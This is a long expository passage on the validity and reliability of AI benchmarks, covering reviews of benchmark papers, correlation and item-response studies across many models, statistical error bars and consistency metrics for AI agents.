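Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them, and reported standard deviations over several runs. They did not analyse the models' errors, which might have shown whether wrong answers came from misreading the problem or from bad reasoning.

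### What the 445 papers reported

The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened the abstracts and left 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. In a check on 50 papers, the model wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review, so the share it missed overall is uncertain. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

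Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the concept they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that researchers use the same term, such as "harmlessness", in several ways. In its recommendations, the review gives 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, and the counts in its appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed, 27 undefined) fit that reading better.

Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. By the review's own figures, only about a fifth gave no definition. Having a contested definition is different from having none, since a paper can define harmlessness precisely even if other researchers prefer a different definition.

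Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's request into a working database query. Many more (40.7%) used constructed tasks, such as answering questions about what each speaker in an invented conversation believes.

Items also have to represent the wider set of problems that the claim covers. In 12.3% of cases, the makers used only convenience sampling, taking whatever items were easy to obtain. According to the results section, another 27.0% combined it with other methods, which makes 39.3% in all, though a later passage mentions only the 27.0%. In 17.1% of cases, the makers drew at least some items at random. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students sit it without calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from them is weak evidence of how well a model solves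 problems with larger numbers.

Exact match was by far the most common metric, and 81.3% of the papers used it at least in part. Only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and about a third with human performance. The review also reports that 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the appendix shows that most of these were 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared benchmark results with results from a setting closer to actual use. That comparison is the most direct evidence of predictive validity, so the gap is more serious than the 31.2% figure suggests.

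### How far the reviewers agreed

A review of this kind is itself a measurement, and its reliability can be checked. One main reviewer coded each paper, but a random 46 papers went to two reviewers independently. Bean and colleagues measured agreement with the Brennan–Prediger coefficient:

coefficient = (observed agreement − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here *k* is the number of possible answers to a question. Two reviewers who chose answers at random would score about 0, and two who always agreed would score 1. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which the researchers call moderate.

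The average includes easy questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.939). The two reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines its concept. With two possible answers, that gives a coefficient of (0.537 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.07, which is barely better than chance. The coefficients were also low for the sampling method (0.12), the realism of the task (0.15) and whether the paper included evidence of validity (0.31). Most of the review's best-known percentages come from these questions, and a different team of reviewers might have produced noticeably different results. The 16.0% for statistics is probably more reliable, because error bars are easy to spot, but the review gives no coefficient for it.

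A high coefficient can also be misleading. The reviewers judged that 435 papers made claims consistent with their definitions and that 18 did not, and the coefficient for this question was 0.85. The reviewers agreed 93% of the time, but two people who said yes to 96% of papers at random would agree about 92% of the time. The coefficient is high only because its formula assumes that guesses would split evenly between yes and no. The double coding is therefore weak evidence that reviewers could tell which papers overclaimed.

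### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. They did not sort them by the three properties, but most fall mainly under one:

| Recommendation | Main property | What it asks of test makers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Validity | State the concept, its limits and its parts, and measure the parts separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Validity | Check whether answer formats or other unrelated demands change the scores |
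| Construct a representative dataset | Validity | Sample items from the whole range of the task, and include reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limitations of reused data | Transparency | Say what came from earlier datasets, what changed and how results compare |
| Prepare for contamination | Validity | Test whether models have seen the items, and hold some items back |
| Use statistical methods | Reliability | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty |
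| Conduct an error analysis | Validity | Find out whether failures come from the concept or from something else |
| Justify construct validity | Validity and transparency | Publish the reasons for choosing the task and metric, with their limitations |

Reworded items also show whether a result is reliable across wordings. Holding items back protects validity but makes a benchmark somewhat less transparent. None of the recommendations covers publishing the models' outputs, so a benchmark could follow the whole checklist without letting outsiders check an individual score.

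The researchers don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, since confidence intervals, for example, may take too much computation. They suggest that authors include the completed checklist as an appendix and explain what they skipped. They did not test whether benchmarks that follow the advice predict behaviour better than others. But much of the advice is ordinary scientific practice, as one of the reviewers remarked, and the case for reporting uncertainty doesn't depend on such a test.

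### The European review of criticisms

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews papers that criticise benchmarks, whereas Bean and colleagues reviewed papers that introduce them. It covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 (about 100 in an earlier version). The researchers started with one well-known critical paper, looked through the papers it cited and later papers that cited it, and did the same for each relevant paper they found.

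They sorted the criticisms into nine groups. Several match problems that Bean and colleagues counted, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and contamination. Others concern the circumstances in which people make and use benchmarks. Companies use high scores in marketing, so they have little reason to look for flaws in the test. A benchmark can also become a standard because it appeared in the same paper as a popular model, whether or not it suits its later uses.

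Some of the cases show how a model can score well for the wrong reason. An image classifier detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had published before 5 September 2021, but none of those published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones.

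Eriksson and colleagues collected criticisms of benchmarks, so they can show that a kind of failure happens and explain how, but they can't show how often it happens. A sound benchmark that nobody criticized would not appear in their sample. They describe excluding papers that introduce benchmarks as a central limitation.

Their review also cites an earlier study of 3,765 benchmarks, which found that only a small minority became widely used. Bean and colleagues count every paper once, so their percentages from the 445 papers describe what researchers publish, and the few benchmarks that developers rely on could be better or worse. An earlier review of 24 prominent language model benchmarks, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, does not suggest that widely used benchmarks are much better. Only four of the 24 came with scripts to reproduce the results, and no more than ten had repeated evaluations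 or reported statistical significance.

### Whether practice has improved

Bean and colleagues' sample ends in 2024. None of the 2026 reviews described here applies the same questions to newer benchmarks, so they provide only partial evidence about those benchmarks.

The types of test have changed. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests between January 2022 and August 2026. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of papers that tested agents rose from 9.0% to 28.3%, and the share that scored models by running their code or checking the results of their actions rose from 16.9% to 28.4%. This may partly answer the complaint that tasks are artificial, although a task on a mock website is still only partly real.

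Over the same period, the share of papers using LLM judges grew from 25.8% to 40.3%, while the share using direct human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. More benchmarks therefore depend on a scorer whose accuracy needs checking. Wang did not record whether papers gave evidence of validity, so the survey can't show whether the newer tests are better justified. Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurately the model had labelled their designs.

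Familiar weaknesses were still common in safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 34% specified which risks they covered. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

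Pass rates can hide large differences in how often users would encounter a failure. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. Multiplying the share of requests not refused by how common the requests are gives about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. The published table gives a figure for sexual content about seven times lower, which does not follow from the table's own inputs. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts.

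According to *FlyAOC* (2026), several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, report results without formal confidence intervals, partly because each task can be expensive to run, with many steps and paid model calls.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compared 40 benchmarks that had documented quality problems with 20 that had none, and found that those with problems were older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9. This could be a sign of progress, since test makers may have learned from earlier mistakes, but researchers have also had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

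### What the papers cannot reveal

Reviews of papers show what authors did and reported, but not whether a particular benchmark is invalid, because a missing justification is not proof of a fault. Similarly, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the 16.0% figure does not mean all the other reported differences are noise. A 30-point gap between two models on 500 items is far too large to be due to chance, even if nobody calculated an error bar, while a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

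A benchmark can also have wrong answers in its key even when its paper describes a careful design, and finding them requires inspecting the items. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an agent that checks tasks one by one and ran it on 168 benchmarks. It found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks, including ambiguous instructions, incorrect answers and software environments that did not work as intended. Expert reviews and independent reports supported its findings. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the ranking of models changed, and average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

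## Studies that compare many benchmarks across many models

A benchmark's paper shows how its makers justified the test, but not what the scores track in practice. Researchers can find that out by running many models on many benchmarks and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If the benchmarks are valid, tests of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and agree more than tests of different concepts (discriminant validity).

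### Two concepts and two methods

Two tests may also agree because they work in the same way. Two multiple-choice exams both reward skill at ruling out wrong options, whatever their subjects. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate the two influences, which is to measure every concept by every method and arrange the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one for a group of models that took four tests:

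| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written | Geography, multiple choice | Geography, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Geography, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Geography, written | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two maths tests correlate at 0.70 and the two geography tests at 0.65 despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergent validity. Tests of different subjects correlate much less, at 0.35 and 0.40 when they share a format and 0.20 when they don't, so format has some effect, but a smaller one than subject. If the 0.70 and 0.65 changed places with the 0.35 and 0.40, the tests would mostly be measuring how well a model handles each format.

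### The comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this design to published benchmarks. They compared whole groups of benchmarks because nobody has built a test of every concept in every format, and because there is no validated test of reasoning, for example, against which to check other reasoning tests.

The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities and 39 about safety. The open models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, based on its makers' description or on the categories of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. To compare two benchmarks, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and −1 if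 the orders are opposite.

The study dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, three models that HELM had also tested ranked in a different order than in HELM, apparently because models were giving answers in the wrong form. For one of these, bAbI, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. Comparing the order of only three models is a crude check, but it can catch faults like this one.

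### Item response models

Rankings are based on averages, which hide the items each model got right. An item response model predicts every individual answer from the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item. The simplest version has one parameter for each item:

P(model *m* answers item *i* correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, also called a latent trait because nobody can observe it directly, and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and 12% if it falls short by 2. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full table of right and wrong answers.

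Desai and colleagues used this to ask whether two benchmarks draw on the same ability. For each pair, they fitted one version that gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then predicted answers that they had held back. Their measure of success, the AUC, is the chance that a version assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities barely improve the AUC, one shared ability describes the pair almost as well. The analysis covered the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores for each item:

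| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

The one-parameter formula assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all eight. Within each benchmark, some items separated models roughly ten times as sharply as others. The gains in the table are therefore approximate. Desai and colleagues treat a poor fit as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

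### Which labels held together

Benchmarks with the same capability label usually ranked the models similarly. The average correlation between them was 0.29 higher than between safety benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, safety detection (recognising harmful text) and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A good result on one bias benchmark is therefore little reason to expect a good result on another.

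The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Except for summarization, which stood apart, two benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label. At the item level, too, a single shared ability described a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark at least as well as it described two reasoning benchmarks. These data therefore don't justify attributing a model's top score on a reasoning benchmark to its reasoning in particular.

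Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, but the average difference was only 0.04, which is too small to be strong evidence.

The benchmarks clearly separated refusal from over-refusal. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusing harmful requests. These benchmarks contain harmless requests that look harmful, and give models credit for answering them. On average, the two kinds of benchmark correlated at −0.42, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The gain from treating the two as separate abilities was also larger than for any other pair of labels. Benchmarks can evidently distinguish two concepts when their makers design them to.

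It is less clear whether refusal and over-refusal are two traits or opposite ends of one. A statistical model with a single shared ability cannot represent benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions, so it will fit them badly even if one trait explains both. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but do not describe doing so for over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one dimension, which they call refusal strictness, with three refusal benchmarks at one end and an over-refusal benchmark at the other. Testers need both scores either way, because a language model can still do well on both when the correlation between them is −0.42.

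### The effect of scoring format

Desai and colleagues compared the influence of format and concept on correlations between the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched against a key, and free responses scored by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two, LLM-judged and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to about zero.

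This evidence is weakened by the overlap between format and concept in the sample. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does, so the apparent effect of format may partly be an effect of concept. The one refusal benchmark without a judge, a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. That supports the format explanation, but it is a single benchmark. A judge's biases could also make the benchmarks it scores look alike, although the results barely changed when the researchers replaced the judge on four benchmarks.

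Comparing the bias benchmarks comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's grid, because several report separate scores for gender and race. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark agreed more, by an average of 0.72. A model might well treat race and gender alike, which would explain the agreement within a benchmark, but not why different tests of gender bias agree so little.

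### BBQ and DecodingTrust-Fair

A benchmark may also fit a different concept better than the one it is labelled with. To test this, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic. They took the benchmark's average correlation with tests of the proposed concept and subtracted its average correlation with tests of its current one, ignoring the signs of the correlations. A positive result favours the new label.

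BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The text doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. For BBQ's accuracy score, the statistic in favour of reasoning over bias was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

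Developers rely on BBQ scores. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A new model could improve on BBQ by reasoning better while remaining just as inclined to stereotype people when a question has no clear answer. BBQ may still detect some bias, since two models that reason equally well may score differently on it. Bias benchmarks also agree so little with each other that even a modest correlation between BBQ and reasoning could exceed the correlations among them.

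DecodingTrust-Fair comes from the *DecodingTrust* tests described earlier. It has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details that include race, gender, age and education, then compares the share of positive predictions across groups. The relabelling statistic favoured knowledge over bias by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24), and the correlation with knowledge was negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequalities may reproduce them in its predictions and so get a worse fairness score.

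To check the method, the researchers also tried to relabel OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, as a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. All three statistics were strongly negative (−0.62 to −0.52), so the procedure doesn't support relabeling every safety benchmark as a test of capability.

### Other searches for underlying dimensions

Desai and colleagues began with labels and checked whether the scores fitted them. Other researchers first use software to find groupings in the scores and then interpret them.

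The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, by Ryan Kearns, uses public results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, but a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Some of the agreement between the tasks therefore comes from larger models doing better at nearly everything.

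These studies usually use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden factors that could produce the observed correlations between scores. Kearns argues that the largest factor in earlier studies of language models was often a proxy for model size. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences a few underlying capabilities, and scores depend on those capabilities plus random error. The structured model did better than ordinary factor analysis on a statistic that penalises complexity, but its absolute fit was slightly worse. Controlling for size also doesn't remove all differences in general ability, because a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one.

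*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, September 2026) extends the item response model to several abilities, so that each item can depend more on one than on another. The institute applied it to 100 models and more than 34,000 items from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. Both dimensions appeared again each time the institute repeated the analysis.

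BBQ aligned much more with reasoning than with safety, as Desai and colleagues also found. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, also aligned much more with reasoning, but negatively, as models that reasoned better got worse safety scores on it. WMDP gives refusals and wrong answers the same credit, so a model can look safe because it is cautious or because it lacks the knowledge. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

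Some benchmarks turned out to measure a mixture of things. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Ai2 found that its requests for things like phishing emails aligned with safety, but that its requests for copyrighted song lyrics aligned much less. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a separate audit of HarmBench on another pool of models, also found that one dimension could not explain the results, though its exploratory analysis did not establish what the other dimensions represent.

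Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked only at safety and found three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The three factors together explained 77% of the differences in estimated ability, while a single factor explained 47%. Benchmarks with similar aims fell under different factors. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but AdvBench fell under contextual harm with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only ones in the study that score answers by searching for set phrases, while all four benchmarks under refusal strictness use language models to judge answers. The factors may therefore partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers.

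| Study | Models analysed | Tests | Main structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks of capability and safety | Capability labels blur together and many safety labels fall apart |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 reasoning tasks | Five factors, with strong overlap that is partly due to size |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks of reasoning and safety | Safety and general reasoning |
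| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | Refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm |

The studies differ in how many dimensions they find because the number depends on what goes into the analysis. Ai2 chose benchmarks of reasoning and safety and found those two dimensions. An analysis of nineteen reasoning tasks produced five factors because finer differences become visible when all the tasks are of one kind. Ai2 also found that the harmless requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark aligned with reasoning, whereas Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench's harmless requests did not fit any capability label. The two sets of requests differ, and an analysis with only two dimensions has no separate dimension for over-refusal. The studies agree that capability tests overlap heavily and that a single safety score combines different things.

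### Other explanations for weak correlations

A weak correlation between two tests with the same label doesn't show that either test is bad. Desai and colleagues compare some safety concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not rise and fall together. It is useful because each sign matters. Similarly, a model can be good at protecting private data and bad at refusing dangerous requests, and a developer needs to know about both.

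The bias label, for example, covers kinds of fairness that can conflict. One benchmark rewards a model for treating groups differently where the situation calls for it, while DecodingTrust-Fair penalises any difference in predictions between groups. A model that ignores group membership would do well on DecodingTrust-Fair and badly on the other benchmark, and neither result would be an error. A low correlation here is a reason to state which kind of fairness a test measures and to avoid substituting one test for another.

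Random error also weakens correlations, as the attenuation formula shows. On 1,000 right-or-wrong items, chance variation in a model's answers adds a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points to its score. This hardly matters if the models' stable scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, because the reliability is then about 0.98. If that standard deviation is only 2 points, the reliability may be as low as 0.62. The researchers excluded some of these cases by removing benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median, but they did not correct the remaining correlations for unreliability.

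Benchmarks may also disagree because some models have had more training relevant to one test than to another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 open models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, a measure based on how often two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order. This means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from about 76%. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how much the models had been trained for each test.

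After equal preparation, benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and medicine, agreed nearly as much as benchmarks in the same category, and one factor explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%. The concepts were therefore no easier to tell apart. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. The new rankings also describe how good a model could become with training, which is of limited use to someone who will use it without further training.

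### Other explanations for strong correlations

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Scores on different benchmarks can likewise correlate because they increase with a model's general ability. Desai and colleagues did not control for it, so their results can't show whether reasoning and knowledge benchmarks would separate among models of similar general ability.

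The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are sampled. Suppose that each benchmark's score is the sum of general ability and an independent skill specific to that benchmark, and that each specific skill has a variance of 25. In a sample that mixes tiny and huge models, general ability might have a variance of 100, and the benchmarks would correlate at 100/125, or 0.8. Among a few leading models with similar general ability, its variance might be 10, and the correlation would be 10/35, or 0.29. A researcher using the mixed sample would conclude that the benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, while a researcher using only the leading models would reach the opposite conclusion about the same benchmarks.

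Desai and colleagues divided their models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, for OR-Bench, was in the same direction but less certain. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on old models, but each half mixed small models with large ones. The newest OpenAI model in the sample was GPT-5 nano, so the findings may not hold among today's leading systems.

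It is also unclear what population the models are a sample of. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others, so 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated people would. An earlier study of the same leaderboard reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

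A more demanding test is whether one benchmark helps to predict another after researchers account for models' general strength. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 models to test whether a machine-translated version of MMLU, an English knowledge test, could replace tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. After controlling for model size and skill in the language, the translated scores still clearly added information in four of seven comparisons. The strongest result was for a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, which share much of their content with MMLU. The translated scores added nothing detectable for a test about Swedish people and events. This second test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so format might again be part of the explanation.

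### When rankings carry over

For some purposes, it may be enough for benchmarks to rank models correctly. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the equal-preparation experiment, discusses when this works in an essay about *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a forthcoming book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not carry over to other datasets, even similar ones, but the ranking of models largely did. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, from noisy web data. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

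Every design in that experiment used the same training data, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. One model may therefore rank higher than another because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt proposes correcting for this with the extra training described above, which gives all the models the same preparation.

Hardt sees a second difficulty in leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Two weak models then join the leaderboard, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, so its average becomes 2 while B's stays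 at 1.67, and B takes the lead even though neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this problem but give more influence to tasks on which scores are widely spread.

Even a ranking that carries over perfectly only helps someone choose between models. The health service in the triage example needs to know whether a chatbot misses fewer than 2% of emergencies, but even the top-ranked chatbot might miss 5%.

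## Experiments that repeat and alter the same task

A benchmark average shows how often a model succeeded, but not whether it would succeed at the same task again. To find out, researchers run each task several times, both unchanged and with simulated faults or changes to the wording or data format.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and both score 80%. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and fails the other two, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

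One measure that separates them is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

This measure is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. Two other common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
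|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The erratic agent looks better if one success is enough and much worse if every attempt matters.

These are the true values, but a tester has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's measured consistency is about 0.49 on average, not 0.36, because a small number of runs will often agree by luck. With *K* runs the expected result is

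true consistency + (1 − true consistency) ÷ *K*

which gives 0.36 + 0.64/5, or 0.488. With a single run, every agent gets a perfect score, because one result can't disagree with itself. With 20 runs, the erratic agent's expected score is 0.39. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. A tester can also remove the bias by multiplying the measured score by *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing by *K* − 1. Here that gives (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4, or 0.36.

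A tester who makes at least *k* runs can estimate pass^k without this bias by calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in five out of six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four runs leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

### Uncertainty from items and from reruns

Repeated runs also make the average more precise, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a benchmark score when a tester runs each of *n* items *K* times:

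standard error = √[(variance between items + variance within items ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*]

Variance between items produces the data noise described earlier, and variance within items produces prediction noise. More runs reduce only the prediction noise, while more items reduce both. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them for an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks. Putting these figures into the formula gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points with one run per task and 4.2 with five. More reruns could not bring it below 4.1, but running four times as many tasks once each would halve it to 2.3.

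The reruns were still informative about consistency. Of the 24 tasks with at least one pass, only 12 had a pass in every run.

A tester who treated five runs of 87 tasks as 435 independent results would report a standard error of 2.1 points, half the correct figure. It is also a mistake to treat results as independent when a benchmark has several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with this design, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

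Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays at 1/4, but reruns can no longer reduce it.

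*evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, points out that two tests of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Comparing models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the gap, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two scores differ by 5 points and each has a standard error of 2. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 and the confidence interval includes zero. If the models' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 and the interval excludes zero.

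### Twelve metrics for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, goes beyond reruns. The version published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used two benchmarks:

- GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used 165 of its questions.
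- τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, after removing 24 with known errors.

The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in five ways, including typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, they made 20% of tool calls fail, for instance by timing out, or changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

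Their twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on |
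| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with rewritten instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
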